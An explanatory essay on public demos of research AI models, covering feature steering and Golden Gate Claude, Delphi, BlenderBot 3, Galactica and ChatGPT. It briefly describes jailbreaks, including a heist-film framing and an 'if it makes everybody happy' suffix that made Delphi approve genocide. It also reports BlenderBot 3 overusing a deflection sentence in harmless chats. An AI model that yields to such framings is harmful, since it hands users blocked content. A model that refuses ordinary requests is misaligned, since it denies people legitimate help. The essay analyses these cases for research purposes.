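# Interactive public releases of research models as evidence and as persuasion

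## What an interactive research release is, and what trying one can show

An interactive research release is a research model or tool that the public can use directly, for a limited time or permanently. AI laboratories and research groups publish most of their findings as papers, which few people outside the field read. A release lets anyone with a browser try the result.

The simplest kind of interactive research release lets visitors chat with a model whose internals researchers have altered. Visitors can ask about anything in an ordinary chat window, and the answers are strange in some consistent way. For example, Anthropic put Golden Gate Claude online for 24 hours in May 2024, after amplifying one concept in the model, the Golden Gate Bridge.

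A playground is a standing website where visitors can inspect a model's internal activity, or alter it and see the effect. A visitor types a sentence and gets back a list of concepts that seem to be active in the model at each word. The visitor then picks a concept, moves a slider to alter its activity, and compares the model's new answer with its usual one.

A public challenge invites anyone to try to make a guarded model break its rules, often for prizes. The visitor gets a question the model should refuse and tries different wordings until a human or automatic judge accepts that the model has given the forbidden answer, then moves on to the next level. Anthropic's public challenge to jailbreak its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters around a chatbot, followed this pattern.

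### What the visitor is handling

When a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. These lists are the model's activations. For the word "poured" in "It poured all afternoon", a mid-sized model might compute four thousand numbers at a single layer.

A concept such as rain usually corresponds to a particular combination of those numbers rather than to any single one. Such a combination is a direction in the space of all possible lists. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that tends to be active when a particular concept is present. A good rain feature would be strongly active on "poured" in the sentence above and hardly active in "She poured the tea".

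To find features, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to break activations down into many features, few of them active at once. Write x for the list of activations. The SAE computes a list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. It then tries to rebuild the original list from those strengths, as x̂ = Df + c. Each column of the matrix D, held to a fixed length, is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts W, D, b and c so as to keep this sum small:

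‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The left-hand term grows when the rebuilt list is inaccurate, and the right-hand term grows when many features are active. The number λ sets the trade-off between them. Four thousand activations might become fifty thousand features, of which a few dozen are above zero for "poured", perhaps including one for rain and another for verbs in the past tense. The SAE learns these features without labels. People, or another language model, label each one afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active. These labels can mislead, because a feature that peaks on rain may also be weakly active on many other things. Typing a new sentence into a playground is a quick way to catch a bad label.

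Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, without retraining or a new prompt. The simplest method adds a multiple of a feature's direction d to the activations x, giving x + αd. The slider in a playground typically sets α. A low α has no visible effect. At a somewhat higher value, a model asked for a holiday plan starts recommending umbrellas, and at a very high value the text may become incoherent.

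A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards are meant to block. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to defeat a certain lock might explain it as dialogue for a heist film. A universal jailbreak is a single attack strategy that works on every forbidden question in a test, so in a ten-question test the heist film approach would have to work on all ten. Red teaming is deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A company might pay a few specialists to spend a week looking for jailbreaks before a launch, while a public challenge opens the same work to people outside the company.

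### Four claims that one demonstration can suggest

Suppose a visitor has spent half an hour with a chatbot steered towards rain, and it worked beautifully. That experience might seem to support any of four claims:

- Existence: turning up a feature can change what a model writes about.
- Reliability: it does so for most concepts and most questions.
- Advantage: it does so better than simpler methods, such as a line in the prompt asking the model to mention rain.
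- Readiness: someone could put it to work now, at a tolerable cost, without spoiling the model's other answers, and with users who may be trying to defeat it.

A successful demonstration is mainly evidence that a technique can work at least once. Judging its reliability also requires knowing how many concepts the team tried and how many of them the technique failed on. Showing an advantage requires testing the rival method on the same task. Readiness depends on the use, since a technique could be good enough for an art project but useless as a safety measure. A technique can also meet one of these standards without meeting another. A method that fails half the time may still beat every alternative, and a perfectly reliable one is of little practical interest if one sentence in the prompt achieves the same result.

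Trying a release can show a visitor that a behaviour exists, but the visitor has to take its cause on trust. A chatbot that mentions rain in every reply may be running on altered activations or on a hidden instruction, and the two can look much alike from the chat window. A playground with a slider gives better evidence of the cause, because the visitor can move the slider back to zero and see the mentions of rain stop, though this still assumes that the slider controls what the organiser claims it controls.

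Organisers often say outright that a research model is not ready for general use. Anthropic told visitors that its altered Claude was "a research demonstration only", and few people would have mistaken it for a product anyway. It is much easier to misjudge a model's reliability than its readiness.

### Picking the best of thirty

If a team tries a steering technique on 30 concepts and puts the best result online, the public will probably see one impressive chatbot whether the technique works on 10% of concepts or 80%. At 10%, the chance that it works on at least one of the 30 is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. At 80%, the chance is almost exactly 100%.

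A visitor who began by thinking the two techniques equally likely to have produced the specimen should now put the probability that the better one did at about 51%, so the specimen is almost no evidence of which technique was used.

Nobody in this story cheats. Anyone preparing a talk picks a striking example, and a public release is a kind of talk. But the sum above probably understates the trouble, since a team chooses more than the concept. If it also tries each concept at five strengths, it has 150 settings to pick from, and a technique that works in only 1% of them will still yield a specimen about 78% of the time. (That assumes the settings succeed or fail independently. Neighbouring strengths don't, so the real figure would be somewhat lower.)

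Choosing concepts at random fixes most of this. If an outsider draws one concept at random and the technique works on it, the odds become 8 to 1 in favour of the 80% technique. Three successes in three draws make them 512 to 1. Three random draws are much stronger evidence than one impressive hand-picked example, and they require little of the organiser beyond the risk of looking bad. The calculation assumes that everyone agrees on whether the technique worked, which is optimistic for steered text.

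Free input also helps, but only with what visitors are free to choose. With an altered chatbot, visitors choose the questions, but the team has already chosen the concept. Ten thousand conversations could establish quite well how dependably that concept takes hold across questions, but we would know no more about the other 29 than before. In a playground, visitors choose the concept too, which is closer to a random draw, provided the menu isn't limited to concepts that came out well. Visitors also post the funniest exchanges and forget the dull ones, so what circulates is the best of a very large number of tries.

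The remaining safeguard is to show baselines beside the demonstration. The release would send the same question to the steered model, the unaltered model, and the unaltered model with a one-line instruction about rain. Without the answers from the prompted model, visitors cannot tell from the demonstration whether steering works better than prompting.

In a public challenge, by contrast, a single confirmed jailbreak is an existence proof that counts against the organiser. The organiser wants to show that no jailbreak exists, which is harder. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, one can say with 95% confidence that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.3%. But real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from each other and from their own failures. A thousand clumsy attempts are also weak evidence about what a skilled person could do with a free month, so the participants'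 skill and available time matter at least as much as their number.

### The train and the flask

Sociologists of science were studying public demonstrations long before chatbots existed. In 1988 Harry Collins published "Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity", a paper about a train crash staged for television.

Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy steel containers called flasks, and the public was uneasy about it. On 17 July 1984, the CEGB ran a 239-ton train into a flask at 100 miles an hour. Millions watched, according to the National Railway Museum's *Operation Smash Hit*. The flask held, losing 0.29 psi of the 100 psi to which engineers had pressurised it, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test* (2020). Collins and Pinch's *Crash!* (2002) quotes the CEGB's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall,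 who told the cameras straight afterwards that if this did not convince people, "they're not going to be convinced by anything".

Collins distinguishes experiments from displays. The people running an experiment do not yet know what will happen, and other specialists can argue at length over whether they did it properly. In a display, people who have already mastered an effect arrange for it to work in front of an audience. On this view, the crash was a display that Marshall presented as a test.

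The CEGB had good reason to expect the result. *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007) describes a four-year programme that cost about £4 million. Engineers dropped models at half, quarter and eighth scale from 9 and 18 metres, and checked their calculations against the damage. In March 1984, four months before the crash, they dropped a full-size flask from 9 metres, and it behaved as they had predicted from the models. Others surveyed 1,535 kilometres of road and rail routes for rock faces, tunnel mouths and high bridges that a flask might hit or fall from. Anyone who wanted to know whether the flasks were reliably safe needed this material, which filled 21 papers at an engineering seminar, but television viewers saw only the crash. An audience cannot tell from a display like this whether there is solid work behind it.

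The audience also could not see what was odd about the set-up. Experts from Greenpeace pointed out that the rails stopped at the point of impact, where a continuing rail might have pierced the flask. They also noted that the wagon carrying the flask had no wheels attached; wheels might have dug into the ground and made the blow worse. The Railway Magazine's *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train* explains that the planners expected the train to derail and thought extra track would make little difference, and that the wagon lay on its side with its wheel assemblies apart to imitate a derailment. Either side may have been right, but Collins was interested in who could take part in the argument. He showed film of the crash to university audiences and asked them to criticise it without prompting, and they always missed the features that Greenpeace's experts had noticed.

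Collins calls the general pattern "distance lends enchantment", a phrase he repeats in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*. The further people are from the work, the more decisively right or wrong it looks to them, so outsiders can be more certain than insiders.

Claude Rosental, another sociologist, describes public demonstrations in *The Demonstration Society* (2021) as tools to prove, persuade and promote, but is more concerned with them as a basic form of social interaction and exchange. Interactive releases fit this account well. The visitor gets some amusement and perhaps some insight, and the organiser gets attention and, if it keeps the logs, a large set of conversations or attacks that would otherwise have cost money to collect. There can also be pressure to demonstrate. "Demo or die!" was a common saying at the MIT Media Lab in the 1980s, and Eckel and Ernst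 (2023), in *Tech*, take it to mean that those who do not demonstrate their technology may disappear.

### When the audience can type anything

By Collins's distinction, a release with an open text box resembles an experiment when visitors ask questions that nobody rehearsed, because the organiser does not know the outcome in advance. The guests at the crash also had a good deal of access, but within set limits. The CEGB's notes for them mention stands about 100 metres behind the point of impact, a running commentary, and a chance to inspect the flask once the wreckage was safe, with a request to keep to the marked route.

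A laboratory that lets the public use its model gives up real control over the demonstration. In the 1660s the Royal Society of London told Robert Hooke, its curator of experiments, to try experiments privately and bring them to a meeting once they worked. When a demonstration went wrong, it sent him home to practise. A laboratory can rehearse the concept and the strength before an interactive release, but not the conversations visitors will have. It gives up more control in a public challenge, because visitors are trying to produce the result the organiser hopes not to see. Of the three kinds of release, the public challenge comes closest to an experiment in Collins's sense, although the organiser still writes the forbidden questions, sets the deadline and decides what counts as a breach.

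But an experiment also needs someone to keep records. The laboratory can read every conversation and count the results, whereas a visitor has perhaps ten exchanges, nothing to compare them with and no knowledge of what happened to everyone else. The same release can therefore be an experiment for the laboratory and a display for the public until the laboratory publishes the counts.

It is uncertain whether trying a的 technique helps visitors understand it better. Seese, Halpern and Hinko note in *Experiencing Physics Demonstrations* that studies have found that physics demonstrations do not promote understanding or retention of the concepts. This finding may not apply to interactive releases, since typing one's own questions is more active than watching a lecturer, but it is a reason not to assume that a memorable session was instructive.

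A vivid demonstration can also hurt the demonstrator's case. In December 1984, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration crashed a remotely controlled Boeing 720 in California to test a jet fuel designed to make post-crash fires less likely. The aircraft burned, and newspapers declared the fuel a failure. Specialists from ICI, which made the fuel and so had an interest in defending it, replied that the crash had been harsher than planned, with a steel pylon entering one of the engines, and that some passengers could have escaped. Few people who had seen the flames could judge that reply. A research model released with an open text box gives the public thousands of chances to produce a similarly vivid failure, and a screenshot of one absurd answer, like a hand-picked success, doesn't show how often such results occur.

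## Early public research chatbots: Delphi, BlenderBot 3 and Galactica

On 14 October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, put a model called Delphi on a public website, where visitors could describe any situation and receive a short moral verdict. Visitors sent about three million queries in a few weeks, and some of the answers they shared were appalling. In 2022 Meta released two research models, the chatbot BlenderBot 3 and a scientific writing model called Galactica. People typed text into all three models and drew their own conclusions from the answers. None of the three had a slider or altered activations.

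### Delphi's verdicts

Delphi's web page was very simple to use, according to The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021). A visitor described a situation and got back something like "It's bad". The accompanying paper, *Delphi* (2021), starts from the difficulty of applying moral rules to particular cases. For example, helping a friend is good, but helping a friend spread fake news is not.

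AI2's researchers took a language model that they had already trained on common-sense questions, and trained it further on 1.7 million moral judgments of everyday situations. Paid online workers had supplied the judgments. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, set out what such training normally amounts to. Write s for a described situation and j for the judgment a worker gave it. Training adjusts the model to make this sum small:

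−Σ log p(j | s)

The sum shrinks as the model gives higher probability to what the worker wrote. A perfectly trained Delphi would therefore predict very well how these workers would judge a new situation, but nothing in its training depends on whether the workers were right.

Delphi's answers agreed with human judgments 92.1% of the time in the laboratory but only a little over 80% of the time "in the wild", according to GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*. Some drop was to be expected, since the public's questions were often unlike anything in the training data.

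Metz (2021), in *Can a machine learn morality?*, reports that the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked Delphi whether he should kill one person to save another, and it answered no. It answered yes when the killing would save 100 people, and no again when it would save 101. Metz also reports that a software developer asked whether she should die to avoid burdening her friends and family, and Delphi gave the much worse answer that she should.

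Other visitors set out to trick the model. Delphi rated genocide as wrong, but some people got an approving answer by adding "if it makes everybody happy". In Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan reported that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as acceptable, but not $15 billion. It also rated mashing potatoes violently to feed one's children as wrong, presumably because the workers disliked violence and the model could not identify harmless cases.

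Not all reactions were hostile. The philosopher Patricia Churchland was somewhat impressed that Delphi could respond at all, but noted that a human ethicist would have asked for more information first.

Within days, AI2 added a disclaimer to the site, and soon afterwards it required visitors to tick three boxes accepting the terms before they could ask anything. The researchers also added filters to correct the output. By version 1.0.4, some of the silliest verdicts had gone, including the one about potatoes. At launch, a visitor who asked about having an abortion read "Delphi says: you should." After the complaints, Metz reports, AI2 described Delphi on the site as a research prototype for modelling people's moral judgments and changed "says" to "speculates".

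The change of verb addressed the main objection, that the page presented a prediction as a judgment. Karlan told Futurism, in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that people would see "Delphi says X" and give it moral authority despite any disclaimers. Yejin Choi, who led the project, called the fear that Delphi would become an authority "an irrational response". She argued that people judge one another constantly without becoming authorities. This argument seems hasty, because someone who hears a friend's judgment knows who the friend is and can ask for reasons, while visitors to Delphi, which AI2 had named after an oracle, got an answer of two or three words.

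Talat and colleagues argue that a moral judgment is by nature a statement about how things ought to be, so a model that produces moral judgments is prescribing, whatever its makers intend. They also argue that an average of opinions is a poor substitute for ethics, because people arrive at ethical norms by arguing and dissenting. They therefore call such a model unsafe "at any accuracy", and deliberately do not base their case on embarrassing outputs.

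Part of this argument is about presentation, and a different page could have answered it. For example, "About 70% of American annotators would call this rude" predicts a judgment without endorsing it. The model was trained to fit a distribution of possible answers, but visitors saw only one, with no sign of how much the annotators might have disagreed. Rewording the page would not answer the rest of the argument, which concerns what people would eventually use such a system for. AI2 gave the critics some support on this point in December 2021, when its newsletter still presented Delphi as "a first step toward machine morality" after the site had started using the word "speculate" (AI2, 2021).

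Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published their considered reply, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), more than three years after Delphi's launch. They describe Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgments of US participants. They add that these participants were mostly educated and white, and that publishing their judgments does not mean endorsing them. They concede that Delphi has little knowledge of other cultures. For instance, it called eating with the left hand in India "normal", though many people there find it offensive. They write that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to guide people's everyday ethical decisions.

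Jiang and colleagues thereby concede most of the objection about presentation, but not the objection to the project, since they still argue for teaching machines from "moral textbooks". To correct biased opinions, they propose combining what a model learns from examples with principles imposed from above, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls.

Meanwhile, the team used the public's queries to improve Delphi. It selected 78,131 of them, about three quarters of which concerned gender, race or another social identity, paid annotators to correct Delphi's answers, and trained a new model, Delphi+, on the result. To measure bias, the researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every disagreement with a statement as an error. The error rate was 1.3% for Delphi and 0.7% for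 Delphi+. The improvement is real, but the test covers the same topics as most of the added data, so it gives little evidence about whether Delphi+ would do better on Austerweil's questions.

### BlenderBot 3 and its conversations

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a chatbot with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), internet access and a long-term memory. Meta published the model and put it on a public web page. AI2 had found a use for its visitors' queries only after collecting them, but Meta planned from the start to keep training its model on the conversations and to release them too.

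Researchers want the public to use their chatbots because paid workers are a poor stand-in, who talk about different things and misbehave in different ways. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) argue in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that nothing really substitutes for deploying a system and seeing what people do with it.

Meta opened the BlenderBot 3 site on 5 August 2022 to adults in the United States who accepted the terms, which allowed Meta to release selected conversations for research. Visitors could give any message a thumbs up or down and mark a bad one as nonsensical, off topic or inappropriate. Meta eventually gathered more than 353,000 conversations from participating users, containing 6.2 million messages and over 155,000 pieces of feedback.

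Xu and colleagues assessed how hostile visitors had been during the first three and a half months. They ran every conversation through a safety classifier, a separate model that flags offensive text, and counted a conversation as adversarial if more than 5% of its messages were flagged. They acknowledge that this threshold is fairly arbitrary. It is also strict, since two flagged messages were enough in a conversation of average length (about 23 messages). About 60,000 of 228,000 conversations exceeded the threshold. Paid workers then rated a sample of messages from both sides.

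| Paid workers' rating | Ordinary conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors' messages: good | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| BlenderBot 3's messages: good | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Visitors' messages: inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| BlenderBot 3's messages: inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |

The chatbot behaved better in hostile conversations than its visitors did. The findings are useful mainly because they are rates, which no visitor could have worked out from a few chats.

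Visitors' thumbs ratings were rather unreliable. Paid workers rated as good 45.8% of the messages that visitors had marked inappropriate and 53.2% of those marked nonsensical. The disagreement was not much worse in adversarial conversations, so trolling explains only part of it, and people also differ about what a bad reply is.

Before learning from the feedback, the team tried to remove careless or malicious users. It trained a classifier to predict whether a reply was good, compared each user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with the predictions, and dropped users who disagreed too often. This raised the classifier's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 labels from paid workers gave 88.8%, and adding the cleaned public feedback raised that to 89.2%. The public had supplied over four times as many labels as the paid workers, but they added less than half a percentage point.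 The comparison somewhat favours the paid workers, because the test also used their labels. But the messages they labelled came from the public site, and those conversations were probably more valuable than the public's feedback.

The classifier, or reward model, could now label every reply in the collection, and the researchers used a smaller version of BlenderBot 3 to compare ways of training on the collected conversations. The reward model labelled 83.3% of the original chatbot's replies as good. Training on everything that visitors had typed lowered this to 79.0%, as one might expect, since the chatbot was learning to imitate visitors, including those who insulted it. Training on all of the chatbot's own replies raised the figure only slightly, to 84.2%.

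A more selective method, which trained the chatbot to imitate replies the reward model scored highly and avoid those it scored poorly, reached 90.4%. For each piece of a poorly scored reply, training lowered its probability relative to an alternative to which the chatbot also gave a high probability. The 90.4% figure is somewhat circular, because the same reward model chose the training examples and scored the results. A separate measure, overlap with replies written by experts, rose only from 16.5 to 17.5. More convincingly, evaluators rated 94.4% of responses from the final model, BlenderBot 3x, as good, against 85.3% for the original.

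Safety training could easily make the chatbot too cautious. The team first trained it to answer provocations with one stock sentence proposing a change of subject. This raised the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations from about 60% to 99.4%. But the chatbot also started using the sentence in harmless conversations, and its score from the reward model fell to 39.7%. The team then varied the sentence and penalised its use where nobody had said anything offensive, which restored the score to 90.4%, with safe replies at 99.6%.

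### Galactica's three days

On 15 November 2022 Meta launched Galactica, a language model trained on a curated collection including 48 million scientific papers. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) says Meta promoted it as able to summarise academic literature, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopaedia articles, among other things. The technical paper, *Galactica* (2022), presents it as a model "for automatically organizing science".

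In the Galactica paper, the model scored 20.4% on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, while Google's much larger PaLM scored 8.8%. It scored 68.2% on recalling equations, against 49.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3. These results are evidence that Galactica was better than those models at these tasks, but much weaker evidence that it was ready for public use. Even the best available model can be a poor tool for solving mathematical problems if it gets about four out of five wrong.

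Visitors soon found that Galactica wrote fluent scientific prose that was often false and sometimes highly offensive. The biologist Carl Bergstrom thought the basic mistake was presenting it as a source of facts. He said the demo behaved more like a fancy version of autocomplete, in an article reproduced in World Culture Pictorial's *Why Meta’s latest large language model survived only three days online*. In a passage quoted by Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*, MIT Technology Review accused Meta of hubris and said large technology companies had a blind spot about what such models cannot do.

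Meta took the Galactica demo down on 17 November. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained in a tweet that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing it", and ended with "Happy?" (Stuff, 2022).

There is a reasonable case behind the sarcasm. *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, an article in The Conversation, points out that the model's code stayed available, so anyone determined to mass-produce fake papers could still do so. Meta had cut off the casual visitors, including scientists who wanted to test the model themselves. The danger was also largely hypothetical. *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a controversy over the model's "potential" to generate misleading articles, and three days is very little time to establish actual harm. Bad articles, however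 many there were, also did not show that the benchmark scores were wrong.

The word "misusing" is the weak point in LeCun's defense of Galactica, because Meta had advertised a model that writes articles. A visitor who asked for an article and got a false one had used the product as described. Some visitors were certainly trying to get embarrassing output, but the complaint about false facts did not depend on them.

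Withdrawing Galactica still looks like a worse remedy than keeping it online with weaker claims. AI2 did the latter with Delphi and later trained a better model on its failures. Meta could have relabelled Galactica as an experimental drafting tool that makes things up, and kept counting its errors. Meta's BlenderBot team was collecting conversations on the same plan at the time.

### Failures that users choose

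Delphi and Galactica show how quickly the public can refute a claim about a model when people can give the model any prompt. Checking a benchmark score takes expertise and computing power, whereas asking for an article on a familiar subject takes a minute.

How quickly users find failures is evidence of how often a model fails. If only one answer in 10,000 were bad, someone who asked ten unrelated questions would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing one. When many people each get absurd answers within a few tries, the model's error rate is probably not tiny.

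The screenshots that circulate are a selected sample of a model's answers. If Delphi had agreed with people 92.1% of the time on three million public queries, it would still have produced about 237,000 answers that people disputed, and at 80% it would have produced 600,000. Either number would be enough to fill social media for months, so someone who had seen fifty dreadful examples would have little idea which rate was correct. A screenshot shows that a model can give a bad answer, and organised red teaming adds a count of the attempts made to get one.

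Paid workers judged 1.1% of BlenderBot 3's messages inappropriate. Even that low rate, applied to the 2.8 million messages the chatbot sent in the period studied, implies about 30,000 inappropriate messages.

How someone got a bad answer also matters. The verdict on genocide makes a striking screenshot, but it took a deliberately perverse question to get it. The developer's question about dying is better evidence of the risk to ordinary users, because a person in distress might ask it sincerely. Allen and Karlan had a related worry that less adversarial visitors might never find the flaws, and might end up trusting Delphi more than those who had tried to break it did.

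Screenshots also go out of date. Metz notes that anyone who repeated the developer's question a few weeks later might have got a different answer from an updated model. A reader who did so could easily have concluded that the original screenshot was fake.

### ChatGPT's warmer reception

On 30 November 2022, thirteen days after Galactica's demo went offline, OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI (2022) called it a "research preview", offered it free and asked for feedback, with a contest to win up to $500 in credits. The first limitation it listed was that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", the fault that had ended Galactica's demo. Slightly rewording a question could also change the answer, much as it had with Delphi.

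In ChatGPT's launch week, Popular Science's *OpenAI’s new chatbot offers solid conversations and fewer hot takes* warned that it still produced misinformation and that people could manipulate it into dangerous responses. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, another DeepLearning.AI piece, made the same complaint in its title but credited the chatbot with more finesse and coherence than its predecessors, and reported a million sign-ups in about a week. ChatGPT drew plenty of criticism, but no comparable demand that OpenAI take it down.

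One explanation is that OpenAI claimed less than Meta, which had promised to organise science. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder, called ChatGPT an "early demo of what's possible". This modesty probably helped, but Delphi doesn't fit this explanation well. AI2 added warnings, made visitors tick boxes and changed "says" to "speculates", and Allen and Karlan still found the output laughable. OpenAI also made a less modest claim in its announcement, of "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs", and most of the million people who signed up had probably not read the list of limitations.

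The form of the answers seems a better explanation. Delphi gave a verdict and Galactica could produce what looked like a finished article, and people expect both to be right. People are more tolerant of mistakes in a chat. ChatGPT's users could question an answer, and OpenAI had trained the model to handle follow-up questions and admit mistakes. Users could also ask for a poem or a joke, which cannot be false in the way an encyclopaedia article can.

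ChatGPT was useful for many tasks, so one failure did not discredit the whole product. Somebody who caught it inventing a fact could still get help with an email a minute later, whereas Delphi only gave moral judgments. But ChatGPT's sign-ups are weaker evidence of usefulness than they look, because Delphi also drew millions of queries, many from people who had come to laugh at it. A better measure would be how many people returned after the novelty had worn off, though Galactica was never up long enough to have such a figure.

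ChatGPT was also less likely to produce offensive output in casual use, though determined users could get round its safeguards. A reporter who had been dismayed by Galactica's antisemitic output immediately tested ChatGPT on the same subject and found at least some safeguards in place, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*.

Probably the form of the answers best explains the difference in tone, and usefulness best explains why people put up with the errors. Two launches cannot settle the question, because Galactica and ChatGPT differed in all of these respects at once. ChatGPT may also have been wrong less often, and checking that would require giving both models the same questions and counting the errors. To isolate the effect of framing, researchers could show people the same false paragraph, label it a scientific reference for some and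 a chatbot's attempt for others, and ask how much they would trust the system that wrote it.

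## Golden Gate Claude: a model with one concept amplified

In May 2024, Anthropic publicly released Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized model at the time. Anthropic had deliberately altered it to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to almost any question, which made it a worse chatbot. The release came in the same week as a research paper on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations.

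### How Anthropic built it

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, recorded activations from a layer halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract concepts. They trained three SAEs on these activations, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). The activations rebuilt from these features captured at least 65% of the variation in the originals, so the features missed a good deal of what the layer computed. About 65% of the largest SAE's features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use.

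The bridge feature came from the largest SAE. The researchers gave the model the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" and listed the features that were most active on the word "Bridge". The list included a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. The most active feature seemed to be specific to the Golden Gate Bridge.

To check this, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 texts that activated the feature on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The text was nearly always about the bridge when the feature was strongly active, but might be about a similar bridge or another San Francisco landmark when it was weakly active. The feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text.

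These tests established what made the feature active. To find out what the feature did to the model's answers, the researchers had to steer with it. Instead of simply adding a fixed multiple of the feature's direction to the activations (x + αd), they clamped the feature, which means holding its strength at a chosen value m whatever the text is about. They first split the activations into the part that the SAE could rebuild, x̂, and the remaining error, e:

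x = x̂ + e

Inside x̂ they replaced the feature's actual strength, f, with m. They left the other features and the error as they were, so the new activations are

x′ = x + (m − f)d

Suppose a model had only three activations per word, the bridge direction was d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the feature's maximum strength in ordinary text was 2. Clamping the feature to ten times that maximum would mean setting m to 20.

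| Word | Original activations | Feature strength f | After adding 20d | After clamping to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lunch" | (3, −1, 2) | 0 | (15, 15, 2) | (15, 15, 2) |
| "Bridge" | (2, 2, 1) | 1.5 | (14, 18, 1) | (13.1, 16.8, 1) |

The two methods give the same result for "lunch" and differ only slightly for "Bridge", where the feature was already active. With either method, the later layers receive "lunch" with a bridge signal ten times stronger than any real mention of the bridge would produce.

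The researchers applied the clamp to every word that the model read or wrote. They usually had to push a feature beyond its natural range to get interesting results, and they suspect this is because they were raising one feature alone, while a concept normally appears with related ones. At around 100 times the natural maximum, the model typically broke down and might repeat the same word endlessly. At 10 times the maximum, the bridge feature made Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's announcement of the public version doesn't state what strength was used, but it describes similar behaviour.

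### What visitors saw and what Anthropic claimed

Visitors reached the altered model by clicking a bridge logo on Claude's regular website. In Anthropic's examples, it suggested spending $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and wrote a love story about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Simon Willison, in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked it to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included wiping away any fog and pouring the chocolate over the bridge. A notice that Willison (2024) copied from the release warned users not to expect "reasonable" responses.

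People loved Golden Gate Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (2024), including a joke by the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that the industry could now stop making language models because this was the best one. Jonathan Mannhart thought a chatbot this enthusiastic would be a great way to learn if he could choose the topic. But a user called Jskf complained that the steering broke the model too much, causing it to misread questions, and wished Anthropic had provided a slider.

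The misreading is an expected result of the method, because the clamp applied to the user's words as well as the model's. A question about lunch therefore reached the later layers with a strong bridge signal on every word. Anthropic later listed this among the technique's weaknesses and suggested steering only the words of the response.

Anthropic wrote that it wanted to "let people see the impact our interpretability work can have". It called the alteration "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations, and contrasted this with adding a hidden instruction or training the model further. It also wrote that the same techniques could change the strength of features related to dangerous computer code, criminal activity or deception, and that with further research this could help make models safer. In a summary of the paper for general readers, Anthropic called the research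 the "first ever detailed look" inside a modern commercial language model.

### What a visitor could check

Anyone could confirm that the model kept bringing up the bridge, even when answering questions Anthropic hadn't chosen. The cause was harder to confirm, because a hidden instruction could have produced similar answers. However, a model told to mention the bridge will usually still understand the question, so the misreadings suggested that more than an instruction was involved. "Scaling Monosemanticity" also describes behavior that would be an odd way to follow an instruction. When the researchers clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, the model alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. But visitors could not rule out a cleverly written prompt, and they could not repeat the procedure because Claude 3 Sonnet was proprietary.

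There is no good reason to doubt Anthropic's account. Templeton and colleagues described the method in detail, and others have obtained similar effects with open models. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports such effects, but also reports that steering was fragile.

The slider that Jskf wanted would have helped visitors confirm the cause and shown them the strength at which the model began to misread them. That would have taught them more about the technique than any number of conversations at one fixed strength.

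Visitors also had no way to tell how much of what they saw was new. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought much of the excitement came from people who had never come across steering before. Researchers had been steering models for some time without SAEs. They would take a few examples of text that expresses a concept and a few that do not, and subtract the average activations on the second group from the average on the first:

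v = average(x with the concept) − average(x without it)

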